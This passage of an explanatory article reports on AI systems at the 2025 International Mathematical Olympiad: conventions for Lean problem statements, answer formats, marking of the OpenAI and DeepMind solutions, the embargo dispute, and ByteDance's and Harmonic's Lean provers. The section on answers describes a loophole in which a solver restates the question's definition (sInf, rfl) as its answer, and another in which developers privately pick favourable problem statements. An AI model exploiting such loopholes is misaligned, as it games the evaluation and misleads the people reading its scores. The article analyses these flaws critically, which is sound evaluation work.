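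All three describe the same lines, but they take different amounts of work to prove. In *IMO 2025 P1*, von Raumer (2025) described trying to prove Myers's version by hand. Mathlib seemed to have no ready-made lemma that turned "this point lies on the line through those two" into an equation in coordinates, and having one made the work much easier. Harmonic's version starts with the equation. Von Raumer thought ByteDance's separation of vertical lines might be the best choice for this problem. Excluding *k* = 2 for *n* = 3 was, he found, "already not that easy" in Lean. Bolton Bailey, working on the same problem for the AI group Numina, had written about 400 lines in a week without dealing with most of the fiddly cases.

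A developer can exploit these differences without publishing anything false. On 28 June, Buzzard pointed out in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025) that teams could choose how to state each problem, and might privately try several versions until the machine made progress on one. Another participant, Justin Asher, knew that the choice could improve a model's performance. The resulting proof would still be valid, since Lean checks it against a faithful statement. But the score would be harder to interpret, because the team would have selected the statement after seeing how the system did. This is best-of-*n* selection applied to the problem statement, and outsiders can't tell how many versions the team tried.

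Myers did not object to developers using their own statements, but he suggested also testing a system on independent ones, which would show how much it gained from the developer's choices. A system could also restate a problem in a more convenient form, provided it proved that the two forms were equivalent. That seems the fairest way to allow a finite version of problem 1, because the system itself would have to justify the simplification.

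### A determine problem from start to finish

In 2025 all five problems outside geometry asked contestants to determine an answer, so the treatment of answers affected almost the whole exam. In Problem 3, a function *f* from the positive integers to the positive integers is "bonza" if *f*(*a*) divides *b*<sup>*a*</sup> − *f*(*b*)<sup>*f*(*a*)</sup> for all positive integers *a* and *b*. Contestants had to find the smallest real constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) ≤ *cn* for every bonza function *f* and every positive integer *n*.

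The answer is 4, and the proof has two halves. The first shows that 4 is large enough and follows the outline in the Lean community's *IMO 2025 Q3*.

Setting *a* = *b* = *n* shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*<sup>*n*</sup>, so for a prime *p*, *f*(*p*) is either 1 or a power of *p*. If *f*(*p*) > 1, then *p* divides *b*<sup>*p*</sup> − *f*(*b*)<sup>*f*(*p*)</sup> for every *b*. By Fermat's little theorem, raising a number to the power *p* does not change its remainder after division by *p*, so *p* must divide *b* − *f*(*b*).

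If infinitely many primes *p* have *f*(*p*) > 1, then *b* − *f*(*b*) has infinitely many divisors and must be 0, so *f*(*b*) = *b* for every *b*, which is well within the bound. Otherwise, *f*(*q*) = 1 for every prime *q* above some number *M*. Suppose that an odd prime *p* has *f*(*p*) > 1. Then *p* divides *q* − 1 for every prime *q* above *M*, so all these primes leave remainder 1 when divided by *p*. The number *p* · *M*! − 1 has only prime factors above *M*, so it should also leave remainder 1, but it leaves *p* − 1, which is a contradiction.

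Hence *f*(*p*) = 1 for every odd prime *p*. The passage from OpenAI's solution uses this earlier step to show that no odd prime divides any value of *f*, so every *f*(*n*) is a power of 2. If *n* is odd, *f*(*n*) also divides *n*<sup>*n*</sup>, which is odd, so *f*(*n*) = 1. If *n* is even, setting *a* = *n* and *b* = 3 shows that *f*(*n*) divides 3<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 3<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 is four times the largest that divides *n*, so *f*(*n*) ≤ 4*n*.

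The second half shows with one example that no smaller constant works. Let *f*(*n*) = 1 for odd *n*, *f*(4) = 16, and *f*(*n*) = 2 for every other even *n*. This function is bonza, and *f*(4) is exactly 4 × 4.

In Lean, the problem needs one gap for the number and another for the proof. The statement below follows Myers's pattern but adds a definition, `Works`, to make it easier to read.

```lean
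import Mathlib

def IsBonza (f : ℕ+ → ℕ+) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b : ℕ+, (f a : ℤ) ∣ (b : ℤ) ^ (a : ℕ) - (f b : ℤ) ^ (f a : ℕ)

def Works (c : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ f : ℕ+ → ℕ+, IsBonza f → ∀ n : ℕ+, (f n : ℝ) ≤ c * (n : ℝ)

def answer : ℝ := sorry

theorem result : IsLeast {c : ℝ | Works c} answer := by
  sorry
```

`ℕ+` is the type of positive integers. `IsLeast` means that `answer` is in the set of constants that work and that no member of the set is smaller. A solver has to replace the first `sorry` with a number and the second with a proof.

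The symbol `ℤ`, for the integers, matters because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. With that subtraction, *f*(*a*) would count as dividing the difference whenever *f*(*b*)<sup>*f*(*a*)</sup> was the larger term, because every number divides 0. The function *f*(*n*) = *Kn* would then be bonza for any positive integer *K*, however large, so no constant would work and the theorem would be false whatever answer the solver gave.

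A correct statement still leaves a loophole. A solver could fill the first gap like this:

```lean
noncomputable def answer : ℝ := sInf {c : ℝ | Works c}
```

`sInf` is the greatest lower bound of a set, so this answer only restates the question, which asks for the smallest such constant. Lean accepts the definition because it describes a real number. The solver must still prove that some constant works, but it need not be the smallest. If the solver shows that *f*(*n*) ≤ 100*n*, the rest follows from general facts about lower bounds, and the solver never has to find the number 4 or the function that attains it.

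When a problem asks for a set, the trick can make the proof trivial. Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, gives a joke example, labelled problem 6 of the 1637 Olympiad, which asks for all *n* such that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> has a solution in positive integers. The proper answer is {1, 2}, and proving it requires Fermat's Last Theorem. A solver that instead copied the question's definition of the set as its answer could finish the proof with `rfl`, which proves that something equals itself.

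A formal rule against this is hard to write. The infimum and 4 are the same number, so any property that Lean can state about one also holds for the other. The rule would have to depend on how the solver wrote the answer. For problem 3 it could require an ordinary numeral, but that would not suit the rest of the exam. The answer to problem 4, for example, is all numbers of the form 6 · 12<sup>*a*</sup> · *m*, where *a* ≥ 0 and *m* shares no factor with 10. A natural way to write this in Lean is as the set of numbers for which suitable *a* and *m* exist, which looks much like a restated question.

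Myers therefore leaves the decision to a human reviewer. Compfiles, a public collection of Olympiad problems in Lean, does the same. Its checker tests the proof, then prints the submitted answer for a person to judge. Judging the answer takes seconds for most Olympiad problems, but even a fully formal test of a determine problem therefore needs a little human marking.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

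Many tests of Lean provers avoided the difficulty by including the answer in the problem statement. Oktai Tatanov, a newcomer to Lean, noticed this on 18 July 2025, in the discussion of the 2025 problem statements. PutnamBench, a benchmark based on an undergraduate contest, listed many models on its leaderboard for systems that were given the answers, but none on its leaderboard for systems that were not. Tatanov asked whether any open-source system could even attempt the Grand Challenge in the form used in Myers's files.

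Rute replied that some benchmarks did leave both gaps open. CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, had a leaderboard for this format that included general models such as Gemini and a specialised prover, Kimina-Prover Preview. Its developers had not trained the Preview version to fill in answers, but they trained the later Kimina-Prover to work out an answer and then prove it in a single run. Rute added that other provers could use AlphaProof's method of testing candidate answers from a separate model, if they were good at both proving and disproving statements.

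Lean users called the version without answers "hard mode", although some objected that it was the normal mode of a competition. The objection is reasonable, since contestants don't receive the answers. Myers calls this version standard mode and the version with answers easy mode. In problem 3, the answer 4 gives a solver the bound to prove and rules out any smaller one. In problem 1, a solver given {0, 1, 3} only has to build examples for those three values and rule out all others. An easy-mode result still shows that a system can find difficult proofs, but it covers only part of the problem.

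### Myers's conventions and the call for one statement

Myers published the conventions with IMOLean, a collection of IMO problems in Lean. By April 2025 it held five of the six problems for each year from 2020 to 2024. Their basic principle is that a statement should include everything contestants have to determine or prove, and nothing that they have to discover. If a problem asks for both directions of an "if and only if", the statement must include both. The formal-imo benchmark, which DeepMind used to test AlphaProof, allows a problem to be split into separate theorems so that a system can earn partial credit. Myers joins all the parts into one theorem.

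A Lean file should contain no comments when an AI receives it, because contestants, who may have the paper in up to three languages, get no notes on how the versions correspond. The Lean statement should also keep the problem's own mathematical concepts, even where an equivalent version is obvious to a human. This is a reason not to use a finite version of problem 1. For problems about games, the translator must make sure that a strategy uses only information the player already has.

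Some rules concern good Lean style, and Myers disagreed with DeepMind about these. In 2024 its team had put each problem into a single theorem, turning special terms into assumptions of that theorem. Myers prefers separate definitions, like `IsBonza` above, because mathematicians working in Lean routinely define new objects and then prove things about them. He also blamed the single-theorem format for DeepMind's failure to get the snail problem into Lean on the first day, and thought the problem was quite straightforward to state with separate definitions. His explanation is plausible, but either format still requires a correct description of the snail's knowledge and strategy.

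Eric Wieser, of the AlphaProof team, proposed another layout on the day Myers announced the conventions. It makes the whole question a function of the answer, so that people can prove two translations equivalent before they know the answer. Myers replied that this layout moved the statement further from ordinary Lean, and that the two translations might use different types of object to represent the answer.

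Even careful translators make mistakes, and Myers warned that the risk was high for statements nobody had yet proved. While comparing IMOLean with Compfiles, he found that the Compfiles version of a 2020 problem omitted two conditions. In this case the two versions were easy to prove equivalent, so the omissions had little effect on the difficulty. Mathlib also lacked definitions that many geometry problems needed. Of the 32 geometry problems from 2006 to 2025 on Myers's list, only 14 could be stated cleanly without adding something to Mathlib, so a benchmark limited to problems that Mathlib can already express would be a biased sample. Myers spent much of the spring adding definitions.

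The version of Mathlib also matters, because a system trained on an older version has learned that version's lemma names and may do worse on a newer one. But if everyone used an old version, entrants would have less reason to share improvements before the contest. Myers favoured a recent version, partly because a useful system has to cope with updates.

On 16 July 2025 Myers posted Lean versions of that year's problems. He said that if more than one developer reported Lean results, they should all use the same statements, either his or another set they had agreed on under public conventions. Developers who did not would have "earned criticism for evading comparability of their results". He exempted systems that took problems and returned solutions in prose and used Lean only internally, but he wanted papers on those systems to report how the Lean component performed on a neutral statement.

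The case for a shared statement is strong. Contestants who read the same language receive the same text, and conventions published in advance let every developer prepare practice problems in the right style. But nobody could enforce the demand, and the statements came out only during the contest. Numina was the only group that had publicly said it would take part. Rute doubted that it would use the shared statements, "for many obvious reasons", but did not say what these were.

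An official translation would have carried more weight. Buzzard had emailed the organisers of IMO 2025 to suggest one "quite some time ago", but had received no reply by 28 June. In *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025), a discussion from the end of July, Myers said that the Chief Coordinator had asked him about providing Lean versions at the start of the contest. A few days later, the conclusion was that all the AI teams wanted the problems only in English. On this account, a lack of demand from the developers was at least part of the reason that no official Lean version appeared.

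### A protocol for solutions in prose

A shared Lean statement would not help with informal solutions. Myers and Buzzard set out rules for these on 28 June, in the discussion that Jiang had started. The coordinators who had marked the contestants' scripts on a problem should also mark the AI's solution to it, and the developer should not mark its own system's work. If the system made several attempts, it should choose for itself what to submit, and the amount of text should be comparable to what a human might hand in. Buzzard stated the rule on submissions more strictly, allowing each system a single solution and barring its developers from choosing among its attempts.

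The requirement for that year's coordinators came from a disagreement about partial marks. Furman considered DeepMind's 2024 score morally a gold, because any student who solved four problems would surely get a point on one of the other two, and so would "LLM slop". Myers replied that team leaders often ask for points by reading a script as if it contained an idea on the marking scheme. Coordinators are practised at refusing such claims, and the most obvious ideas on problems 3 and 6 may earn nothing.

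Since the marking schemes are confidential, only the coordinators could apply them to a machine's work in the same way. Myers said developers who wanted this kind of assessment should have contacted the organisers well before the contest. He thought marking would be easier for Lean solutions with no partial credit, provided the formal statements were correct and someone checked the answers.

The length limit supports the selection rule, because without it a system could submit dozens of approaches in one document and leave the coordinators to find the good one. The protocol makes the marking comparable, but not the conditions under which the systems worked. It does not limit how many attempts a system makes before it chooses one, or how much computation it uses, so a developer could follow every rule and still give its system far more resources than a rival's.

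It also could not make developers report failures. Patrick Massot, another Lean user, had heard that DeepMind was not interested in competing in 2025, because a gold-level score would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure, though he added that this might be a bluff. Buzzard worried that teams with poor results would say nothing, and that work done in private could not be reproduced. He feared "possible chaos" that July, partly because some people could have bet large sums on whether he would declare the Grand Challenge achieved. Myers expected that teams in a hurry might announce their results while many of the people best placed to comment were still busy at the contest or travelling home from Australia.

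## July 2025: natural-language solutions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and who marked them

The hurried announcements that Myers expected came within a month. On 19 July 2025, just before the contest's closing party, OpenAI announced that a language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems. Both systems wrote informal solutions without using Lean. Their score was exactly the gold threshold, and 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher.

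### From the exams to the announcements

Contestants sat the two papers on 15 and 16 July in Sunshine Coast, Australia, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). OpenAI's team waited until the organisers posted the problems, after the students had finished, and then gave them to its model. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researcher Noam Brown remembered starting at perhaps 1 am and going to bed while the model worked. DeepMind did not say in its announcement when it ran its own model.

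The medal thresholds were public by 18 July. On 19 July, the IMO issued a closing-day statement, which a Lean user copied into the discussion Jiang had opened. According to the statement, the organisers had invited a selection of AI companies to a "fringe event" to present their work to students, and these companies had "privately tested" closed-source models on the year's problems. The closing ceremony took place later that day, followed by OpenAI's announcement and then the party. DeepMind published its result on Monday 21 July.

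The IMO had no category for AI systems, so Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) was misleading when it reported that only Google had officially entered the competition. The IMO described the companies' efforts as private tests. Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind had arranged for people at the IMO to look at its answers.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Alexander Wei, who led the project, announced OpenAI's result in a series of posts on X. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces the posts and many of the reactions. Wei described an experimental reasoning model that OpenAI did not plan to release for several months. He said it had read the official problem statements and written its proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access.

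OpenAI's core team was Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu, and the last phase of their work took about two months. They said they had made progress on training models for tasks whose results are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning is simplest when a program can check the answer, as in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A proof several pages long can't be checked this way. OpenAI said its new methods worked on proofs, but did not explain how it decided which proofs to reward.

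Hsu told Scientific American, in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), that the team had also increased thinking time from minutes in earlier models to hours. In the Sequoia interview, Brown said that they had scaled up parallel computation too and that the system had a "multi-agent component", but he would not go into detail.

A time limit is less informative when a model works in parallel, since a hundred copies running for four and a half hours do 450 hours of work. OpenAI did not disclose how many copies it ran, how much computing power they used or how the system chose one proof for each problem. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* put the probability that the run cost over $1 million at 80%, but this was an outsider's guess.

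OpenAI also stressed that the model was not built for the IMO. Jerry Tworek, another of its researchers, wrote that the company "did very little IMO-specific work". Brown, however, mentioned months of collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematical data. The two statements are compatible if Tworek was referring to the methods and Brown to the data. In Asher (2025), *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion among Lean users, Andy Jiang pointed out that a general training method can still produce a specialised model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned by a general method but only played Go. Nobody outside OpenAI could test how general the model was, because the company had not released it.

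The model submitted nothing for problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column of a 2,025 × 2,025 grid. An obvious arrangement leaves a diagonal uncovered and fills each row with one tile on either side of the uncovered square. The first and last rows need only one tile each, so this takes 4,048 tiles. The minimum is 2,112.

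Hsu said in the Sequoia interview that the team had used a lot of computation on problem 6 and that the model had eventually returned "no answer". Wei considered this one of the most encouraging results, since earlier models tended to produce a convincing but wrong proof. Returning no answer lowered the score only if a wrong attempt would have earned partial credit, and 45 contestants did get a single point on the problem.

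### What DeepMind disclosed

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of Gemini that explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. The model worked from the official problem descriptions and finished within the four-and-a-half-hour limit. The year before, experts had translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof had run for days.

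DeepMind was more open than OpenAI about the help it had given its model. It trained this version further with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. It also gave the model access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and included general hints in its instructions on how to approach IMO problems. In the acknowledgements, DeepMind thanked dozens of outside experts for providing data and evaluations.

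Luong and Lockhart don't make clear whether DeepMind used the collection of solutions only in training or also let the model consult it during the run. Training on it would be like a contestant's years of practice, but consulting it during the run would be more like bringing a book, which contestants may not do. Brown specifically said that OpenAI had not used retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while it is answering. The hints are also hard to assess, because DeepMind's announcement did not include their text. Advice to test small cases first would probably matter little, while advice suited to that year's problems could matter a great deal.

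Luong and Lockhart do not mention tools in their account of the 2025 run. Willison wrote that the model had used neither tools nor the internet, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a blog post that takes its title from DeepMind's. Luong told Axios that the model was "very close to the main Gemini model". DeepMind planned to offer a version to mathematicians and other testers before releasing it to paying subscribers. Like OpenAI, DeepMind did not say how much computation the model used or how many solutions it explored in parallel. It also did not report what the model had produced for problem 6.

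| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 July | 21 July |
| Score | 35, from problems 1–5 | 35, from problems 1–5 |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools and internet | None | None, according to Willison |
| Extra help | No retrieval; prompt not disclosed | Collection of solutions; general hints |
| Parallel work | Yes, amount not disclosed | Yes, amount not disclosed |
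| Problem 6 | No solution submitted | Not reported |
| Markers | Three former medallists per problem, hired by OpenAI | IMO coordinators, not named |
| Marking scheme | Not disclosed | "Same criteria as for student solutions" |

In a post quoted at length in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the mathematician Terence Tao listed ways a team leader could raise students' scores without writing the solutions. The leader could let all six students work together, steer them towards promising approaches, or submit only the best of their six solutions. Tao said he would not comment on self-reported results whose developers had not disclosed their method before the contest, and added that this was not aimed at any single result. Neither OpenAI nor Google had disclosed its method in advance, so his rule applied to both scores to the extent that they were self-reported.

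### Two sets of correct proofs

Both companies published their solutions, so anyone could check the mathematics. Epoch AI compared them and found no logical gaps in either set. The two systems often used similar arguments but wrote them up very differently.

**Problem 1**, about covering a triangular grid of points with lines, was the easiest for people. The main step is to show that, for *n* ≥ 4, one of the *n* lines must run along a side of the triangle. The three sides contain 3(*n* − 1) points. A line that doesn't run along a side meets at most two of them, so *n* such lines cover at most 2*n* points, which is less than 3(*n* − 1) when *n* ≥ 4. A line along a side is never sunny. Removing it leaves a smaller triangle and the same number of sunny lines, and repeating this reduces the problem to *n* = 3.

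A person can see at once that the remaining points form a similar triangle. Chen's reference solution covers the repeated removal in one sentence, but both models used paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suggested that the models lacked the spatial intuition to take the shortcut. The longer argument is just as valid, but a marker has more to check.

The biggest difference was in problem 2, which concerns two intersecting circles and asks for a proof that a certain line is tangent to a third circle. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, report that DeepMind's model gave a classical geometric proof of the kind the problem's setters presumably had in mind. OpenAI's model turned the problem into equations and manipulated them for more than 300 lines. A marker can follow DeepMind's proof as a series of geometric facts, but has to check OpenAI's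 algebra line by line, since one wrong sign could invalidate the conclusion.

On problems 3, 4 and 5, both models took the straightforward approach that people usually take. Problem 4 asks which numbers can begin an infinite sequence where each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term (divisors other than the number itself). If a term *N* is a multiple of 12, these divisors are *N*/2, *N*/3 and *N*/4, so the next term is 13*N*/12. If *N* is a multiple of 6 but not of 4 or 5, they are *N*/2, *N*/3 and *N*/6, which add up to *N*, so the sequence repeats *N* forever. For example, 72 is followed by 78, which then repeats. The rest of the proof has to rule out every other kind of starting number. Davis and Marcus found OpenAI's solutions to this problem and to problem 1 considerably longer and less well organised than DeepMind's.

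Problem 5 is a game in which Alice and Bazza take turns choosing non-negative numbers, starting with Alice. On turn *n*, Alice must keep the sum of the numbers chosen so far at or below *λn*, where *λ* is a fixed positive number. Bazza must keep the sum of their squares at or below *n*. A player who cannot choose a number loses. Contestants had to find the values of *λ* for which each player can force a win.

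If *λ* is greater than 1/√2, Alice can play 0 for many rounds. After *k* rounds, the squares of Bazza's numbers add up to at most 2*k*, so the numbers themselves add up to at most *k*√2. Alice's next limit is *λ*(2*k* + 1), and the difference between that limit and *k*√2 grows linearly with *k*. Eventually the difference exceeds √(2*k* + 2), and Alice can choose a number whose square alone is above Bazza's limit.

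If *λ* is less than 1/√2, Bazza can answer each number *x* with √(2 − *x*²). The two squares in each round then add up to exactly 2, which keeps Bazza within the limit, and the two numbers add up to at least √2. After enough rounds, the total exceeds Alice's limit. At exactly 1/√2, neither player can force a win. A complete solution needs both strategies and the boundary case, and must show that each player can keep to their own limit throughout.

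### How much should a marker fill in?

The clipped notes quoted earlier from OpenAI's solution to problem 3 were typical of its style, which Wei called "a little atrocious" in the Sequoia interview. Brown said the team had considered asking ChatGPT to rewrite the proofs more readably, but had decided to post the originals for transparency. This was the right decision for anyone assessing the model, because ChatGPT might have repaired gaps while tidying the prose.

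Readers disagreed about how clear the proofs were. One Lean user in Jiang's discussion skimmed some of them and thought them efficient and quite clear, while another could not understand them and concluded that the score would depend on how charitable the marker was. In Asher's discussion, Alex Meiburg reported that some people praised the style as unambiguous, while others said they would deduct points from a student for it. Meiburg preferred it to the smoother prose of other models, in which a phrase such as "by a standard result" sometimes hides an invalid step.

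Davis and Marcus compared OpenAI's proofs to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker, a mathematician who keeps muttering reassurances. They did not think the model should lose points for this, since IMO markers accept many untidy solutions.

They are right that markers should not deduct marks for untidiness alone. But a marker reading compressed notes has to decide whether a missing sentence was too obvious to write down or was never part of the argument. Coordinators face the same question with students' scripts. DeepMind's solutions were written in ordinary textbook prose and left less for a marker to fill in.

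### OpenAI's markers

Three former IMO medallists marked each of the model's solutions independently, and OpenAI finalised the scores once all three agreed. Wei said in the Sequoia interview that OpenAI had hired the markers from outside the company. Wei also checked the solutions, out of curiosity, before sending them to the markers.

The three markers were qualified, and three independent opinions are better than one. But OpenAI chose and paid them, and it did not publish their names, their marking scheme, or whether they agreed from the start. The final score would have been unanimous even if one marker had first wanted to deduct a point and the others had persuaded them not to.

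The arrangement also did not meet the protocol that Myers and Buzzard had proposed in June, under which the coordinators who marked the students' work on a problem would also mark the AI's solution to it. Myers wrote on 19 July that he did not think any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had assessed OpenAI's scripts.

The main evidence for OpenAI's score of 35 is therefore the proofs themselves. They were public from the day of the announcement, when the result was attracting enormous attention, and critics complained about their style but did not identify a mathematical error. Official coordinators would very probably have given these complete solutions the same total.

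### What "officially graded" meant

Luong and Lockhart of DeepMind made a stronger claim, that their company was among the first to have its results "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators". They quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the score of 35 and said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said this was the first official gold-level grading of an AI system.

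Some of those who marked the students' scripts objected to this description. On 22 July, *IMO 2025*, by a volunteer grader, called any claim of official grading a misrepresentation "at best". It also said that at the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company other than OpenAI took laptops to graders and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot.

The grader's story shows that at least one company was looking for markers informally after the official marking had finished. The grader did not name the company. It could have been DeepMind, but other companies had also tested models at the contest, so the story is not evidence of how DeepMind obtained its marks.

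Coordinators were also concerned that there were no formal rules for AI entries and that nobody had explained what an official certification would consist of. They worried too that a company could keep a poor result to itself, whereas a student's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero.

DeepMind's claim and the grader's complaint can both be accurate. DeepMind says that coordinators marked its solutions by the criteria used for students and that the IMO's president endorsed the outcome. The grader took "official" to mean the whole process of coordination.

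DeepMind did not say how many coordinators read each solution, whether they had marked students' work on the same problem, or whether a Problem Captain took part. Without these details, "certified by the IMO's president" is a safer description than "officially coordinated". Davis and Marcus went further than DeepMind, writing that the model had run "under the supervision of the IMO". This contradicts the closing note of DeepMind's own announcement, where the company wrote that the IMO had confirmed the submitted answers but had not validated the system, process or underlying model.

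### Dolinar's two statements

Dolinar had been more guarded in his closing-day statement, two days before he endorsed DeepMind's score. He welcomed the progress of AI models but warned that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computation, any human involvement and whether anyone could reproduce the results. He added, however, that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it.

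AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reported both statements, while Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quoted the warning in an article about mathematicians' doubts. A reader who saw only one of the statements could misunderstand the IMO's position.

The two statements are compatible because the first is about how a system produced its answers and the second is about whether those answers were correct. A coordinator can give a proof seven points without knowing whether one model wrote it in an hour or a thousand copies worked on it all afternoon. DeepMind makes the same distinction in its closing note.

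The two announcements differ in emphasis. DeepMind's title, with the words "Officially achieves gold-medal standard", suggests that the IMO had confirmed the whole performance, including that the system kept to the time limit and had no human help. Readers had only DeepMind's word for those two conditions, just as they had only OpenAI's word that its own system had met them.

### The disputed embargo

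The timing of OpenAI's announcement caused more anger than the way its solutions were marked. Critics said that the IMO had asked AI companies to wait so that the students could enjoy their success. The people involved agreed that there had been some kind of request, but disagreed about its terms.

| Account | Who made the request or held the view | How long to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Noam Brown, OpenAI | One IMO board member, speaking to OpenAI | Until after the award ceremony |
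| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind | The IMO Board, to all AI labs | Until experts had verified the results and students had received their acclaim |
| Harmonic | The IMO Board, to the leading AI companies taking part | 28 July |
| Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI | Agreed at meetings between the IMO and cooperating companies on 16 July | 28 July or later |
| Joseph Myers | The general view among coordinators | At least a week after the closing ceremony |

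Brown wrote that nobody had ever asked OpenAI to wait longer, and that he was the only person at the company who had spoken to anyone at the IMO. Samin quoted an unnamed person involved, who expected the IMO would have included OpenAI in the 16 July meetings if OpenAI had asked in advance to cooperate. In that person's view, OpenAI didn't know the agreed date because it had chosen, "by default or otherwise", not to take part.

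According to Brown, the IMO invited OpenAI by email about two months before the contest to take part in a Lean version. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and the IMO never approached it about a natural-language version.

Accounts also differed on when OpenAI posted. One that circulated that weekend, which *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) reproduces, put the announcement before the closing ceremony. Brown said, in a post that Willison quotes, that it came after the ceremony, at about 1 am in California and 6 pm in Queensland. The grader in *IMO 2025* wrote that an AI company had announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals, which fits Brown's version. So does the time of Wei's first post, 5.50 pm in Queensland, which anyone can calculate from the post's identifying number. OpenAI therefore probably posted after the ceremony,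 but certainly before the closing party.

At that party, Myers discussed the announcement with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's Secretary General. With her agreement, he reported that the Jury and coordinators generally felt it was "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the contest. He said that he was not speaking for the IMO or its Board, and he had not been able to discuss it with Dolinar.

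On this evidence, OpenAI kept to the only request it acknowledged receiving. No published document shows that it had agreed to wait until 28 July or had even heard of that date. According to the same account that put the post before the ceremony, the organisers had directly asked OpenAI not to announce immediately after the contest. That claim came without a name or date, and may be a garbled version of Brown's conversation with the board member. Still, OpenAI could have found out more about the organisers' wishes than it learned from one conversation, and waiting an hour after the medals gave the students very little time in the spotlight.

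DeepMind announced its result on 21 July, also a week before the date in Harmonic's and Samin's accounts. One rumour blamed Google's marketing department for the weekend's delay. Luong told Axios that the company had been waiting for the IMO to certify the result, and Hassabis said that DeepMind now had permission to publish. Neither said when the IMO had given permission or whether OpenAI's post had prompted it. Harmonic, which had also tested a system on the problems, had announced on 20 July that it would hold its results until 28 July.

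## July 2025: Lean solutions from ByteDance and Harmonic

OpenAI and DeepMind had chosen prose, but two other companies tested systems that wrote proofs in Lean. ByteDance took part at the IMO's invitation. On 23 July, *ByteDance Seed Prover Achieves Silver Medal Score in IMO 2025* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) reported that the company's system, Seed-Prover, had earned a silver-level score of 30 points. Harmonic waited until 28 July, the date it said the IMO had requested, to announce that its system, Aristotle, had solved problems 1 to 5, which would be worth a gold-level 35 points.

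### Scores and running times

*Seed-Prover* (Luoxin Chen, Jinming Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the IMO committee required all submissions by 18 July, which gave ByteDance about three days. By the deadline, ByteDance had completely solved four problems and partly solved problem 1. It finished problem 1 after four more days of searching.

| Problem | ByteDance: points | ByteDance: time | ByteDance: proof | Harmonic |
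|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Four extra days for the full proof | 4,000 lines of Lean | Solved in Lean |
| 2 | 7 | 2 seconds | Prose, from a geometry engine | Solved by a geometry engine |
| 3 | 7 | 3 days | 2,000 lines of Lean | Solved in Lean |
| 4 | 7 | 3 days | 4,000 lines of Lean | Solved in Lean |
| 5 | 7 | 1 day | Lean, length not reported | Solved in Lean |
| 6 | 0 | Not reported | None | Unsolved |

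Problem 2 is the only one that ByteDance clearly solved within a contestant's time limit. ByteDance may not have seriously attempted problem 6, on which it scored zero, since the *Seed-Prover* paper mentions Lean searches only for problems 1, 3, 4 and 5.

Harmonic did not say how long Aristotle took. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked on 31 July, in the discussion that Meiburg had opened, but got no answer there. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, gives the model's size but no running times. Both companies eventually solved the same five problems, so ByteDance may have silver and Harmonic gold only because ByteDance counted just the solutions it had finished by 18 July.

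Later descriptions did not always make this distinction clear. The abstract of ByteDance's paper says that its systems took part in the IMO and fully proved five problems, but the paper does not mention until its evaluation section that one of the proofs came after the deadline. Achim and colleagues credited ByteDance with a gold-medal score, which neither ByteDance nor the IMO had claimed.

### How Seed-Prover builds a proof from lemmas

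AlphaProof had searched for a proof one tactic at a time. Seed-Prover is a language model that writes a whole Lean file, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. ByteDance trained it to begin each file with lemmas, which are smaller results that help to prove the main one. Here is a toy example of the format:

```lean
lemma square_even (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n * n) := by
  exact h.mul_left n

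theorem main_result (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n * n + n) := by
  exact (square_even n h).add h
```

If the proof of `main_result` failed, Lean could still accept `square_even`, and the system could store and use it in another attempt. A failed attempt at an IMO problem can therefore produce dozens of verified facts and identify the lemmas the system still has to prove.

Seed-Prover has three settings that use different amounts of computation. The light setting makes 8 to 16 attempts at a problem and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, which takes an hour or two. It uses about as much computation as 64 to 256 separate attempts without revision, but it solved a problem from 2022 that took 8,192 such attempts.

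The medium setting adds an inner loop. When the system can't prove a lemma it has proposed, it treats the lemma as a separate problem and makes eight attempts at it, with eight revisions each. This was enough to solve problem 5.

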